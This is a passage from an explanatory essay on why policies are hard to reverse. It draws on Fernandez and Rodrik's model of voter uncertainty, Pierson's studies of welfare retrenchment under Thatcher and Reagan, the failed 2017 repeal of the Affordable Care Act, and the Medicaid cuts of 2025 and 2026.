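Tullock advised against creating such privileges in the first place. AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* finds the same problem in Adam Smith's discussion of tariffs, where keeping a tariff does harm but repealing it can cause real disorder.

### Voters who cannot tell whether they would gain

A medallion owner knows what repeal would cost, but most people facing a large reform know much less about how it would affect them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show in *Resistance to Reform* that this uncertainty alone can lead voters to keep a bad existing policy, such as a tariff.

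Suppose 51 people in an electorate of 100 would gain 5 each from a reform, and the other 49 would lose 1 each. If everyone knew which group they were in, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. Now suppose that 49 people know they will gain, while the other 51 know only that two of them will. Each of the 51 has a 2 in 51 chance of gaining 5 and a 49 in 51 chance of losing 1, so their expected loss is about 0.76 each. All 51 vote no, and the reform fails by 51 to 49, even though it would have produced a net gain of 206 and everyone could have known in advance that a majority would benefit.

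Everyone in this example is rational, and nobody is afraid of risk. But the result does require that each person's vote count equally, regardless of how much that person has at stake. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that if the winners could turn the size of their gains into influence at no cost, every reform that raised total income would pass.

A trial would solve the problem. Once the reform was in force, the two unexpected winners would learn that they had gained, and the next vote would go 51 to 49 in favour. Argument could not have shown them this beforehand if nobody knew who they were.

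But the 51 uncertain voters would also have reason to reject the trial, because they can foresee that a majority would want to keep the reform afterward and that 49 of them would then go on losing. In this example, someone with the power to act against the majority would have to begin the trial.

Fernandez and Rodrik think that something similar happened when Taiwan and South Korea opened their economies to trade in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed the reforms against the wishes of business, which later became their staunchest defender. We can't tell from this change of attitude alone whether businesses learned that they were among the winners, or invested in exporting and then defended what they had built, as Coate and Morris would predict.

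Uncertainty can also lead voters to adopt a reform that leaves most of them worse off. In one of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, rescaled to 100 voters, 10 people know they will gain 30 each. Among the other 90, 20 will gain 30 and 70 will lose 6.7, but nobody knows in advance who will gain and who will lose. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 1.5, so the reform passes unanimously. Afterwards, the 70 losers know who they are and can repeal it by 70 votes to 30.

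Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo, because voters find out how a reform affects them only if they adopt it. They can then change their minds, but they go on rejecting a reform they have never tried. This model is the most encouraging one for a trial, since the majority repeals a policy that disappoints it. But the 70 losers must be able to tell that the reform has hurt them. Repeal also depends on the voting rule, because the 30 winners could block it if they controlled even one veto point.

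Compensation could change the first vote if people trusted that it would be paid. In the first example, the 51 winners could promise 1 to each of the 49 losers, at a cost of less than 1 per winner, so that nobody would lose. But once everyone knows who has won, the winners can use their majority to stop the payments. The uncertain voters can foresee this and may reject the offer from the start.

Fernandez and Rodrik show that voters may reject a reform they believe is temporary, even if they would have accepted it as a permanent one. If workers must pay for training to benefit from the reform, a short trial may not give them time to recover the cost.

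### What a second vote measures

Ciccone disputes the conclusion that uncertainty favours the status quo. In Fernandez and Rodrik's trade model, workers pay part of the cost of changing jobs before they learn the rest, so they can end up supporting a reform they would have voted against if fully informed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 workers vote on a reform that would last for two terms and raise pay in a neighbouring trade by 3.5 per term. To enter that trade, a worker must take a course costing 5, and only then learns what the move itself will cost. The move will cost 40 of the workers nothing and the other 60 workers 3 each. The reform also raises prices, which costs everyone 0.1 over the two terms.

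With full information, the 60 would know that they had to spend 8 to gain 7. They would stay where they were, lose 0.1 from the higher prices and vote no, and the reform would fail by 60 to 40. Without that information, each worker expects the move to cost 1.8 on average, and so expects a net gain of 0.1. All 100 vote for the reform and take the course.

By the time the 60 learn that moving will cost them another 3, they have already paid for the course. Spending 3 more to gain 7 is worthwhile, so they move too, and over the two terms each ends up 1.1 worse off than without the reform. Yet at the start of the second term, all 100 work in the better-paid trade and would lose from repeal, so they all vote to keep the reform. A government that treated this vote as a verdict on its original decision would conclude that everyone had benefited, when a majority would have been better off if it had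 never proposed the reform.

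## What happened when governments tried to cut established welfare programmes?

Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister in 1979, and Ronald Reagan, who became US president in 1981, both said openly that the welfare state was too big. If a determined government could reverse an established programme, theirs should have been able to. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson examined their attempts at retrenchment, which means cutting a social programme or changing its structure so that it provides less. He found that most programmes proved resistant and that each government significantly cut only a few.

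Thatcher's and Reagan's attempts to cut welfare programmes are an imperfect test of how hard it is to reverse a policy. Both leaders objected to the programmes on grounds of cost and principle, but most voters liked the programmes. Their record shows how hard it is to cut something people want, and a policy that had plainly failed might have fewer supporters.

### Why cutting is not expansion in reverse

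Governments can claim credit for creating a benefit but can expect mostly blame for withdrawing one, because the losses are concentrated, the savings are spread thinly, and loss aversion makes recipients react more strongly. In *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, Pierson (1996) concluded that retrenchment is mainly a matter of avoiding blame, and that theories of how welfare states grew do not explain well how they shrink.

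According to one such theory, strong unions and left-wing parties produce large welfare states, which suggests that programmes should shrink when unions decline. In Britain, the share of workers in unions fell from over 55 per cent in 1979 to 35 per cent in 1993, but social spending hardly changed. Pierson argued that mature programmes no longer depended on unions because they had their own interest groups. By the late 1980s the AARP, the organisation for older Americans, had 28 million members and 1,300 staff. In many countries, nearly half the electorate received either a benefit or a wage from the welfare state.

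Another theory was that governments find cuts easier when there are few veto points, the stages at which opponents can block a change. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons should therefore find cuts easier than an American president does. But voters in such a system also know whom to blame, and a government that expects their anger may not use its power. Pierson thought it was impossible to tell from theory alone which effect was larger, so having few veto points doesn't necessarily make a policy easier to reverse in practice.

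### What Thatcher and Reagan managed to cut

Between 1979 and 1990, British public spending on education, health, housing and income transfers fell from 26.1 to 25.6 per cent of trend GDP (national output with booms and slumps smoothed out). The American figure rose from 17.3 per cent in 1979 to 17.9 per cent in 1989. These totals, summed from figures in Pierson's 1996 article, mask large differences between programmes.

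His book rated retrenchment in Britain as high in pensions and housing, low in income support and health care, and low to moderate in sickness and disability benefits. Clayton and Pontusson (1998), in *Welfare-State Retrenchment Revisited*, dispute some of these ratings. Income support, for instance, included unemployment insurance, which the government cut sharply, and a universal child benefit that lost 14 per cent of its real value during the 1980s. A means-tested benefit for poor families grew at the same time, but they think it odd to call this low retrenchment for that reason.

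The National Health Service is a better example of resistance. When Thatcher's government explored ways to privatise it, the public outcry was so strong that ministers ended the decade promising that the service was safe with them. The government also tried to restrain local councils' social spending through a new local tax, the poll tax, whose unpopularity helped end Thatcher's career. Yet the same government sold off nationalised industries and rewrote labour law, so it could force through large changes elsewhere.

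Reagan won most of his cuts to welfare programmes in his first year. Congress reversed a decade of growth in housing programmes for the poor, and cut unemployment insurance and Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash benefit for poor families. But it rejected further cuts in 1982. No member of Congress sponsored Reagan's plan to hand AFDC and food stamps over to the states, and in his second term Congress expanded several programmes for the poor.

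Across his cases, Pierson did not find that programmes for the poor were the easiest to cut, although many people believe they are because their recipients have little influence. Cutting a small programme for the poor saves little money, and conservatives objected more to the universal programmes that required high taxes. How easily a programme could be cut depended more on its details, including whether payments rose automatically with inflation and whether the government could share responsibility for the cuts.

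### Two public pensions

The sharpest contrast was between Social Security and Britain's State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS), which added an earnings-related pension to the flat-rate basic one. *“Policy Feedbacks” and Political Change* (Pierson, 1992) compares American and British attempts to reform pensions. In 1980, public pensions replaced an average of 66 per cent of a retired couple's previous earnings in the United States, but only 47 per cent in Britain. Social Security was also forty years older than SERPS, which Parliament passed only in 1975.

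In 1985 the British government proposed to abolish SERPS after a short transition. Opposition was overwhelming and included the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' organisation that usually sided with the government. The employers calculated that the private pensions meant to replace SERPS might pay less than half as much. Ministers abandoned abolition and made cuts that sounded more technical. They reduced the pension from 25 to 20 per cent of qualifying earnings. The calculation would use average earnings over a whole working life, with some allowance for years spent caring for others, instead of the best twenty years. A widow or widower would inherit half the pension instead of all of it.

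Suppose a woman earned an average of 10,000 pounds a year in her best twenty years and 8,000 a year over her whole working life. Under the old rules her pension would be 2,500 pounds a year, and her widower would inherit all of it. Under the new rules she would get 1,600, and he would get 800. Together, the three changes would cut her pension by more than a third and his inherited pension by two-thirds, though none of them sounds drastic on its own.

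This was possible because SERPS was young. It had few pensioners to defend it, and replacing it meant a smaller double payment than replacing a mature scheme. Many employees also had pensions from their employers, and the government offered tax incentives to those who took out private ones. Even so, the National Audit Office expected that by 1993 the reform would have cost 5.9 billion pounds more in tax than it had saved on SERPS.

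In the United States, Reagan's 1981 proposals provoked the surge of letters from older people described earlier. When Social Security's trust fund ran into difficulty, Republicans would not act without Democratic agreement. A bipartisan commission negotiated a rescue, which Congress passed in 1983. It included taxing the benefits of better-off recipients, which politicians could describe as either a tax increase or a benefit cut. Democrats' consent protected Republicans from blame, but the need for it ruled out radical change.

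This comparison can't isolate the effect of a scheme's age, because American pensioners also had a much stronger lobby and a more generous benefit to protect, and Britain had a different system of government. Still, SERPS shows that a ten-year-old scheme can be cut deeply, though by then SERPS was too well established to be abolished quickly.

### The sale of council houses

Before Thatcher, local councils rented homes to a large part of the British population. Her government gave tenants the right to buy those homes at a discount, and they bought about 1.5 million. It also cut subsidies for the remaining tenants. Public spending on housing and some smaller items fell from 3.4 to 2.1 per cent of trend GDP between 1979 and 1990, one of the largest proportional falls in Pierson's data.

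Tenants would normally have fought such cuts, but those who could buy a house cheaply had a good reason to support the policy, so tenants did not resist as a group. Pierson treated the episode as an exception to his rule because ministers could claim credit from the new owners as well as from taxpayers. The sale also used policy feedback against an existing programme by giving former tenants property that they would defend. This made the cut itself hard to reverse, since a later government that wanted the homes back would have had to buy them or take them from their owners.

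Few programmes have an asset that a government can transfer to the people losing the service. A health service can't sell patients their future treatment at a discount, and a flood-prevention scheme has little of value to sell to the farmers it pays.

### Germany and Sweden under greater pressure

The 1996 article added two countries with larger welfare states and severe budget problems. In Germany, most parties accepted that an ageing population would make pensions unaffordable. The government negotiated with unions, employers and the opposition, and in 1989 every party except the Greens voted for a reform. The reform lowered pensions slightly, raised the retirement age and increased contributions, but kept the basic system. German spending on education, health, housing and transfers fell from 32.5 to 29.4 per cent of trend GDP between 1979 and 1990, the largest fall among the four countries.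 Yet in the 1990s, as the costs of reunification mounted, the government created a new insurance scheme for long-term care.

Sweden had the more acute crisis. Unemployment, including people on government job schemes, rose from 3 per cent in 1989 to over 12 per cent in 1993. The budget went from the largest surplus in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to the largest deficit. The centre-right coalition that governed from 1991 to 1994 seemed to have an ideal opportunity to rebuild the welfare state on a smaller scale, but instead it reduced unemployment benefits from 90 to 80 per cent of previous earnings, made people wait longer for benefits and raised the retirement age by a year. It sought the Social Democrats' support for its emergency measures and lost the next election to them.

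Pierson concluded from the Swedish case that even a severe crisis leads mainly to smaller benefits within existing programmes. To persuade voters that the crisis is real, a government needs the opposition's agreement, which it will not get for abolishing the system. A crisis therefore makes cuts easier without making radical change much easier.

### How governments reduce the political cost

Jensen, Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer (2019), in *Dismantling the Welfare State? after Twenty-five years*, stress that Pierson's 1994 book was also about how politicians succeed in cutting welfare. It described strategies of obfuscation, division and compensation. His 1996 article gave equal attention to sharing responsibility with opponents, as Swedish, German and American politicians did.

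Obfuscation, or making cuts harder to notice, can produce large savings if a government is patient. Thatcher's government stopped raising the basic state pension in line with wages and linked it to prices instead. If wages grow 2 per cent a year faster than prices, after twenty years the pension will be about a third smaller than under the old rule. Yet the pensioner's payment never falls, and its purchasing power stays the same. Politicians can also delay the cuts. In 1995, congressional Republicans proposed deep cuts in social programmes but scheduled most of the major ones for 2000 or later.

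A government can cut benefits for some recipients and spare others, which gives them less reason to resist together. It can also compensate those whose opposition it fears most, as the tax incentives for private pensions did. These strategies make cuts possible, but they also make the outcome depend less on what the public thinks of the policy. Compensation uses up part of the saving, and when few people can see a cut, citizens have little chance to say whether they agree with it.

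Retrenchment can also work indirectly. Jensen and colleagues recount the book's distinction between programmatic retrenchment, such as lower benefits, and systemic retrenchment, which makes future cuts easier. A government might pursue systemic retrenchment by reducing tax revenue, turning public opinion against welfare, changing the rules for making decisions or weakening the groups that defend programmes. The political scientist Peter Starke objected that the idea of systemic retrenchment confuses a cut with its possible causes and depends on a guess about what later governments will do. But the idea is useful for thinking about reversibility, because a government that can't remove a policy today may be able to make it easier to remove later.

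### Did stable spending mean stable protection?

Pierson looked for large shifts towards means-testing or private provision, and for changes in benefit rules that transformed a programme. By that standard, most of the cuts he studied were minor. Clayton and Pontusson replied that this standard allowed too wide a range of changes to fall between a small adjustment and a complete overhaul. They also thought spending as a share of GDP was a misleading measure.

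If unemployment doubles and a government halves unemployment benefit, it spends the same amount in total, but each unemployed person receives half as much. To allow for this, Clayton and Pontusson divided social spending, adjusted for inflation, by the number of people who were unemployed or over 64. In Sweden, this figure grew by 5.7 per cent a year between 1960 and 1980, but by only 0.8 per cent a year from 1980 to 1993. Between the same periods, annual growth in Germany fell from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent. Surprisingly, given Thatcher's reputation, it fell least in Britain, from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent.

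These figures show slower growth rather than a reduction, and they count spending on medical care for schoolchildren as though it went to pensioners and the unemployed. Data on individual benefits are stronger evidence of cuts. Clayton and Pontusson report that the share of earnings a British worker could expect to receive over five years of unemployment fell from more than 27 per cent in the late 1960s to about 18 per cent in the mid-1990s. The proportion of Britons in households with less than 40 per cent of the median income, after taxes and benefits, rose from 3.1 per cent in 1979 to 5.3 per cent in 1991.

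Clayton and Pontusson also found that governments had restrained public services more than cash benefits. The number of British government employees fell by almost 29 per cent between 1988 and 1994. Part of this fall was probably reclassification, because hospitals that became self-governing trusts were no longer counted. But Swedish public employment also fell, by 12 per cent in four years. These cuts count against the theory that concentrated interests prevail, since public employees are among the most concentrated and well-organised constituencies. One possible reason is that patients notice a slow decline in a service less readily than pensioners notice a smaller payment. Clayton and Pontusson put more weight on an alliance of employers and workers in export industries, who wanted to contain the cost of the public sector but keep their social insurance.

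Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme (2003) measured the benefits that individuals in 18 countries could claim between 1975 and 1995 as a share of wages. They found a substantial decline, which also seemed to depend on which parties governed. The link to governing parties contradicts the common reading of Pierson's 1996 article, that ideology had stopped mattering. However, as Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Risky business?*, a benefit falls as a share of wages whenever wages rise faster than it does, even if no politician has decided to cut it.

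Benefits can also shrink without a vote through policy drift, in which a policy's effects change because its rules stay fixed while circumstances change. For recipients, the result may be much the same as a cut that was voted for. Jacob Hacker argued in 2004 that American politicians had let social programmes fall behind new risks, sometimes deliberately. In an earlier example, AFDC payments did not rise automatically with prices, and Pierson notes that they lost more real value under President Carter, when inflation was high, than under Reagan. In Sweden, the share of working-age people with jobs fell from 84.4 per cent in 1990 to 72.7 per cent in 1996. Since many Swedish benefits depended on having a job, this pushed more people onto means-tested assistance without any change in the rules.

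Veto points protect recipients from repeal but not from drift, because stopping drift requires a new law, which opponents can block at the same veto points. A policy may therefore be very hard to repeal and still lose most of its effect.

### What would have happened without Thatcher and Reagan?

Podestà (2018), in *Was Pierson right?*, raised a different objection, that the book inferred the two governments' effect from what happened while they were in office, when other causes could have pushed spending up or down. He used the synthetic control method, which combines other countries into a substitute that resembles Britain or the United States before the change of government.

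Suppose that spending on a benefit rises from 10 to 11 per cent of GDP under Thatcher, but from 10 to 13 per cent in the substitute. The estimated effect of her government would be a reduction of 2 percentage points, even though British spending rose. Podestà compared several measures in this way and found that neither government had significantly altered its country's welfare state. A later version, *Did the conservative resurgence matter?* (Podestà 2020), reported significant effects on particular components, but several of these were not ones the book had stressed.

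Podestà's finding supports the view that Thatcher and Reagan achieved less than they wanted, but it doesn't show that benefits stayed generous. If Britain and the comparison countries cut benefits at the same pace, the method would find no effect. Korpi and Palme could therefore be right about a general decline while Podestà is right that Thatcher and Reagan had little to do with it.

The evidence still supports the claim that governments rarely abolish a mature and popular programme outright. AFDC is the clearest exception among these cases, since in 1996 Congress replaced it with fixed grants to the states and set a five-year lifetime limit on benefits. The evidence gives much less support to the claim that welfare states hardly changed. Jensen and colleagues defend the 1994 book by pointing out that it never ruled out substantial cuts and explained when to expect them. Still, a citizen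 who accepted a policy as a trial would find little reassurance in these cases, because governments usually trimmed programmes slowly, often without saying so, rather than openly deciding that a policy had failed and ending it.

### Do voters punish cuts?

The argument about blame avoidance depends on two assumptions, that governments risk losing votes when they cut welfare and that voters respond more to losses than to gains. Lee and colleagues tested this with records of changes to pensions and unemployment protection in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and Denmark from 1957 to 2014. They classified each change as a cut or an expansion and compared it with support for the government in opinion polls the following year. Most earlier studies had looked only at cuts, although governments often expand one part of a programme in the same year that they cut another.

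In Britain, each pension cut was associated with a loss of about 1.2 percentage points of support, and each expansion with a gain of 0.7. For unemployment protection, the figures were a loss of 0.6 points per cut and a gain of 2.3 per expansion. Danish voters also rewarded pension expansions and punished pension cuts, but expansions of unemployment protection were associated with a small loss of support. Lee and colleagues concluded that voters reward expansions about as much as they punish cuts.

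The estimates are rough because they count each change as one event regardless of its size, and because expansions of British unemployment protection were rare. The stated precision of the British results also depends on treating the data as only two groups, one for each governing party. Governments choose when to cut, and if they cut only when they expect little punishment, the measured punishment will be smaller than what an ill-timed cut would bring.

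Even so, the results suggest that governments can compensate for cuts with expansions. A British government that cut pensions once and expanded them once in the same year suffered no clear loss of support. Voters may still be loss-averse without voting accordingly. But politicians have to decide before they know how voters will react, and Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that most of them acted as though cuts could seriously damage their chances of re-election. That fear may keep a programme in place even if its recipients would have forgiven the government by the next election.

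## Why did the attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act fail in 2017?

In January 2017, Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress after promising for almost seven years to repeal the Affordable Care Act. President Obama had signed the law in 2010 without a single Republican vote for the final bill, and its largest benefits had begun only in 2014. It was younger and more divisive than most of the programmes that Thatcher and Reagan tried to cut. Republicans still failed to repeal it, in the end by one vote in the Senate.

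### What the law did and who gained from it

The law opened Medicaid to nearly all adults with incomes up to 138 per cent of the federal poverty line, many of whom had not qualified before because they had no children at home. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that states could decline this expansion, but 31 states and Washington, DC had accepted it by May 2017. People with higher incomes, up to four times the poverty line, could get subsidies for private policies sold on new marketplaces. Insurers had to accept people with existing illnesses, cover a standard set of treatments and let parents keep their children on a policy until age 26. To stop healthy people from waiting until they fell ill to buy insurance, the law's individual mandate required most Americans to have insurance or pay a tax penalty. By September 2016 the number of people without insurance had fallen by more than 20 million,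 to 28.2 million.

The Affordable Care Act brought providers and insurers new customers. *Healthcare Reform Repeal Efforts in the United States in 2017* (Hoornbeek, Lanese and colleagues, 2018) explains that the law's drafters courted these industries and the business lobby because all three had helped to block earlier reforms. American hospitals have to treat patients who cannot pay, and by one estimate, hospitals in the states that expanded Medicaid saved 6.2 billion dollars on unpaid care. Two hospital associations commissioned a study of repeal, which estimated that hospitals would lose at least 165 billion dollars in revenue.

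### The votes in Congress

While Obama was president, the House voted more than fifty times to repeal the law, knowing he would never sign the bills. In 2017 Republicans held 52 of the 100 Senate seats. They used budget reconciliation, a procedure that exempts certain tax and spending bills from the usual sixty-vote threshold, so they could lose two of their own senators and still win with the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

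The House passed its bill on 4 May by 217 votes to 213. The Congressional Budget Office, Congress's nonpartisan agency for estimating the effects of bills, expected it to leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. The agency's *H.R. 1628, the Better Care Reconciliation Act of 2017* (2017) estimated that the Senate's replacement bill would leave 22 million more uninsured and reduce deficits by 420 billion dollars over the decade. Much of the saving came from cuts to Medicaid, which the Joint Economic Committee's *CBO Explainer*, a summary by the bill's Democratic opponents, put at 772 billion dollars by 2026.

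Some of these people would presumably have dropped insurance that they had bought only to avoid the mandate penalty. The Week's *CBO estimates Senate health-care bill would leave 22 million more uninsured* notes that the CBO expected 15 million more uninsured in the first year and attributed this to the end of the penalty. But opponents of the bill could truthfully quote the total of 22 million, which was far easier to grasp than the details of Medicaid funding.

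The Senate rejected the replacement bill 57 to 43 on 25 July. The next day it voted 55 to 45 against a plan to repeal much of the law first and find a replacement within two years. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1628, Obamacare Repeal Reconciliation Act of 2017* (2017) estimated that this plan would increase the number of uninsured people by 17 million in 2018. Republican leaders then offered a much smaller bill, which removed the individual mandate's penalty and suspended a similar one for employers but left the Medicaid expansion and the subsidies in place. Many of its supporters saw it mainly as a way to open negotiations with the House. The bill failed 51 to 49 early on 28 July, when the Republicans Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain joined every Democrat in voting against it.

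### Did the threat of repeal create support for the law?

Republicans who gained insurance through the law often still disliked it. Jacobs and Mettler followed a panel of Americans through the law's first years and found that people could credit it with improving their access to care while still judging it mainly by their party loyalty. In *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2022) extended the panel to 2018 and argue that the repeal attempt partly overcame this loyalty. They define a policy threat as a situation in which opponents who want to repeal or weaken a policy gain control of the institutions that could do it. This excludes the House votes under Obama, which had no chance of becoming law.

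On this account, a credible threat to people's benefits makes them notice what they have and triggers loss aversion. A man with diabetes may give little thought to the rule that stops insurers from refusing him until senators propose to weaken it.

The panel began with 1,200 adults in the autumn of 2010, including 200 extra people from households with incomes below 35,000 dollars. Interviewers questioned them again in 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018. Respondents rated the law from 1 (strongly unfavourable) to 9 (strongly favourable). They also said how much the law had affected their family's access to care and how much health care would matter to their vote. The analysis accounted for each person's previous answer, so it measured change in opinion.

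Strong Republicans' predicted rating rose from about 3 in the earlier waves to about 4 in 2018. Strong Democrats' rating, at about 6, changed less. Support rose by about 0.65 points more among people with low incomes than among people with higher incomes. The threat of repeal also led strong Democrats to give health care more weight in how they planned to vote, and strong Republicans to give it less.

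Support for the law rose more among people who reported no effect on their own access to care than among those who reported a great deal, and by 2018 the two groups supported it about equally. Mettler and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the threat of repeal made people notice benefits they had overlooked. But these respondents still reported no effect on themselves, so concern for a sick relative, or for protection they might need later, seems to fit their answers better than the discovery of a personal benefit.

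The study has no direct measure of salience, loss aversion or threat. It treats 2018 as the year of threat and compares it with the four earlier waves, so anything else different about 2018 could have contributed. Only 58 per cent of the original respondents took part in both 2010 and 2018, although people who had disliked the law dropped out only slightly more often than people who had liked it. Different statistical methods gave the same pattern but generally smaller effects. The 2018 interviews took place more than a year after the Senate votes, so they aren't evidence that support had risen in time to influence any senator.

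Michael Sances and Joshua Clinton partly filled that gap by pooling 200 surveys from 2009 to 2017. They found that approval of the law grew more in states that had expanded Medicaid, especially after the 2016 election made repeal likely, but the average difference was only about 1.5 per cent.

### Patients, hospitals and states

Even a real change in opinion, such as a one-point rise on a nine-point scale, doesn't put pressure on a senator by itself. *The Affordable Care Act and Mass Policy Feedbacks* (Campbell 2020) reports that the law's effects on political participation are small, sometimes contradictory and often temporary. One study it cites found that the Medicaid expansion raised turnout in presidential elections and lowered it in congressional ones, while the expansion of private insurance did the reverse.

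She attributes much of this weakness to the law's design. Pensioners can easily recognise one another and know who pays them. Someone who gained insurance from the Affordable Care Act might have a Medicaid card, a subsidised private policy or a place on a parent's policy, and could not tell who else had benefited. Private companies often handled the insurance, which hid the government's role. Insurance also does less than a pension to solve the problem it addresses, because many insured people still face bills they can't afford.

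Protest may have mattered more than voting in defeating the repeal bills. Disability activists and parents of disabled children fought the bills fiercely. According to Campbell (2025), in *Policy Feedbacks and Medicaid on Its 60th Anniversary*, their efforts seem to have worked, though the evidence is only anecdotal because surveys rarely identify these groups.

She finds stronger feedback among state governments and providers. The federal government at first paid the whole cost of covering newly eligible Medicaid recipients, and later paid 90 per cent. A state that cut 100 million dollars from this coverage would save 10 million of its own money and lose 90 million in federal money. Republican governors in Arizona, Nevada and Ohio chose to expand Medicaid, and no state that expanded it has since reversed the decision. Hospitals and nursing homes operate in every congressional district and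 employ people who vote there.

The Senate votes fit this account reasonably well. Seven Republicans voted against repealing the law without a replacement, and five of them represented states that had expanded Medicaid. One of the five, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, said she worried about people who had benefited from her state's expansion. Still, most Republican senators from such states voted for the bill.

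Hoornbeek and colleagues looked for the same pressure in 95 letters, press releases and other public advocacy documents that seven national organisations produced about the 2017 bills. Three associations of doctors and hospitals produced 58 of these and the insurers' association produced 12. All four groups opposed repeal. The two large business organisations that still opposed the law, the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business, produced only 14. The remaining 11 came from a smaller, liberal-leaning business group that defended the law.

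That is a striking change from earlier decades, when providers and insurers helped defeat health reform. But the number of documents is a poor measure of influence, since most lobbying doesn't produce a press release. Hoornbeek and colleagues call their work exploratory and did not try to measure how lobbying affected the votes. They also could not separate the groups' financial interests from their party ties.

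### Why the repeal fell one vote short

In July 2017, California Healthline's *GOP Failure To Replace The Health Law Was Years In The Making* listed the difficulty of taking benefits away as only one of several causes of the failure. Republicans agreed on the slogan "repeal and replace" but had never agreed on a replacement. Conservatives wanted to remove as much of the law as possible, while moderates wanted to protect people who relied on it. President Trump celebrated the House bill in public but later called it "mean" in a meeting with senators.

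The lack of an agreed replacement can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans didn't have one in 2015 either. That year, Republican senators passed a very similar bill to repeal the law first and replace it later, which Obama vetoed. Capito and Murkowski voted for that bill but against the 2017 version, which would have taken effect. The law had also given people insurance they could lose, so a replacement mattered more than it had before 2010, when Congress could reject a health reform without offering them anything else.

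Policy feedback explains much less about the size of the Republican majority. With the 54 Senate seats they had held in 2015, Republicans would probably have passed the last bill. The Senate's reconciliation procedure meant they did not need sixty votes, but it applied only to measures with a direct effect on the budget, so they could not use it to repeal all the rules for insurers.

Public opinion might also have moved towards the law without any policy feedback. Voters often want less change as the government delivers more, so they shift away from the governing party's position. Mettler and colleagues tested for a general shift after the 2016 election and found none on Social Security spending or immigration. But voters could have reacted only on health care, where Republicans were trying to change the most. Support for the law rose more among people with low incomes, which points to feedback.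 It also rose among people who said the law had not affected them, which is harder to attribute to feedback.

The contest was so close that any of several causes could have changed the result. Policy feedback best explains the defeat of the two larger bills and the leaders' decision to offer a smaller one. It explains less of the 51 to 49 vote, since the smaller bill would have left the most valuable benefits unchanged. McCain, who cast the deciding vote, had complained in a widely reported speech that the Senate was bypassing its normal procedures.

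### The parts that Congress did remove

Less than five months later, Congress passed the main part of that last bill in a December 2017 tax law, which reduced the penalty for being uninsured to zero. The Trump administration had already stopped the payments that compensated insurers for lowering some customers' medical bills, and it spent less on telling people when they could enrol. In 2019, Congress also repealed the law's taxes on medical devices, health insurers and expensive employer insurance.

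Doctors, hospitals and insurers all supported the individual mandate, and some of them issued joint statements to save it. They also defended the payments to insurers, with support from the Chamber of Commerce, but they lost on both issues. Organised support was evidently not enough to protect provisions that few voters would miss. The mandate had always been unpopular with supporters of both parties, and ending the penalty saved the government money because fewer people would sign up for subsidised insurance. Republicans could then use the savings to pay for tax cuts.

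Insurers may also have weakened their own case for the mandate. Early in 2017, their association told a House committee how the market might work without one, apparently because it considered repeal inevitable. It campaigned to keep the mandate only later.

Congress therefore kept the benefits and removed some of the provisions that paid for them or encouraged healthy people to enroll. Partial repeal makes a policy harder to judge. If premiums had then risen sharply, opponents would have blamed the law's original design, supporters would have blamed the removal of the penalty for being uninsured, and both could have been partly right. A trial policy would face the same problem if a legislature removed its least popular part before the review.

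### The Medicaid cuts of 2025

On 4 July 2025, President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which combined tax cuts with the largest reduction in Medicaid since the repeal attempts. The Senate had passed it by 51 votes to 50, again through reconciliation. The Los Angeles Times article *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) reports expected Medicaid cuts of more than 900 billion dollars over a decade. The cuts in the failed Senate bill of 2017 were in the same range, at 772 billion dollars, though the two figures cover different years and are not adjusted for inflation.

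The law left the Medicaid expansion in place but made it harder to use. Many adults covered by it must show that they work or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month or study at least half-time. States must check their eligibility twice a year instead of once. The law also restricts immigrants' eligibility (KFF, *Which States Will Be Affected by Key Medicaid Provisions*, 2026) and limits the taxes that states levy on hospitals and other providers to finance their share of Medicaid. According to Money Talks News' *Medicaid Work Requirements Hit 43 States by Jan. 1*, the Congressional Budget Office expected the work requirements alone to leave nearly 5 million more people uninsured. Adults who lose Medicaid for not meeting the requirements also can't get subsidies for a marketplace policy. Congress separately let an enhanced version of those subsidies expire at the end of 2025.

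Hospitals opposed the Medicaid cuts, as they had in 2017, but this time they lost. Their defeat is evidence against the claim that the constituency formed by the Affordable Care Act could block large cuts. It is weaker evidence against Pierson's account of retrenchment, in which politicians hide and delay cuts rather than abolish a popular programme. Congress set the work requirements to start on 1 January 2027, and Mother Jones' *Looming Medicaid Cuts Could End in Disaster* (2026) reports that Congress deliberately chose a date after the midterm elections. Missouri's provider tax will take until 2032 to fall from 5 to 3.5 per cent. People who lose coverage under the work requirements will usually get a letter from a state office about missing paperwork, with little to connect the loss to a vote in Congress.

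Nebraska's Medicaid work requirement, which started in May 2026, shows how this works. More than nine in ten people due for renewal in July and August qualified, but the state refused to renew coverage for 533. Only 43 of them had failed the work requirement; the other 490 had not supplied the information, and nobody knows how many of those were working. *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an economist's estimate that new enrolment was also about 25 per cent below what he had expected, although applications had not fallen nearly as much.

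The feedback account predicts nothing if a programme's cuts count as evidence for the account as much as its survival does. If Congress had openly ended the expansion and met no resistance, that would have been strong evidence against the account. The account would also look weak if the cuts took full effect and neither states nor providers tried to stop them. By early December 2026, there had been considerable resistance. Officials from 25 states sued in June to block the work requirements, and in October a federal court ruled that the administration's definition of people too ill to work was unlawful. On 13 November the administration allowed states to delay removing people until July 2027, which Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, describes as time to test and improve their systems. About a dozen states said they would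 use the delay, Iowa declined, and the others had until 11 December to decide.

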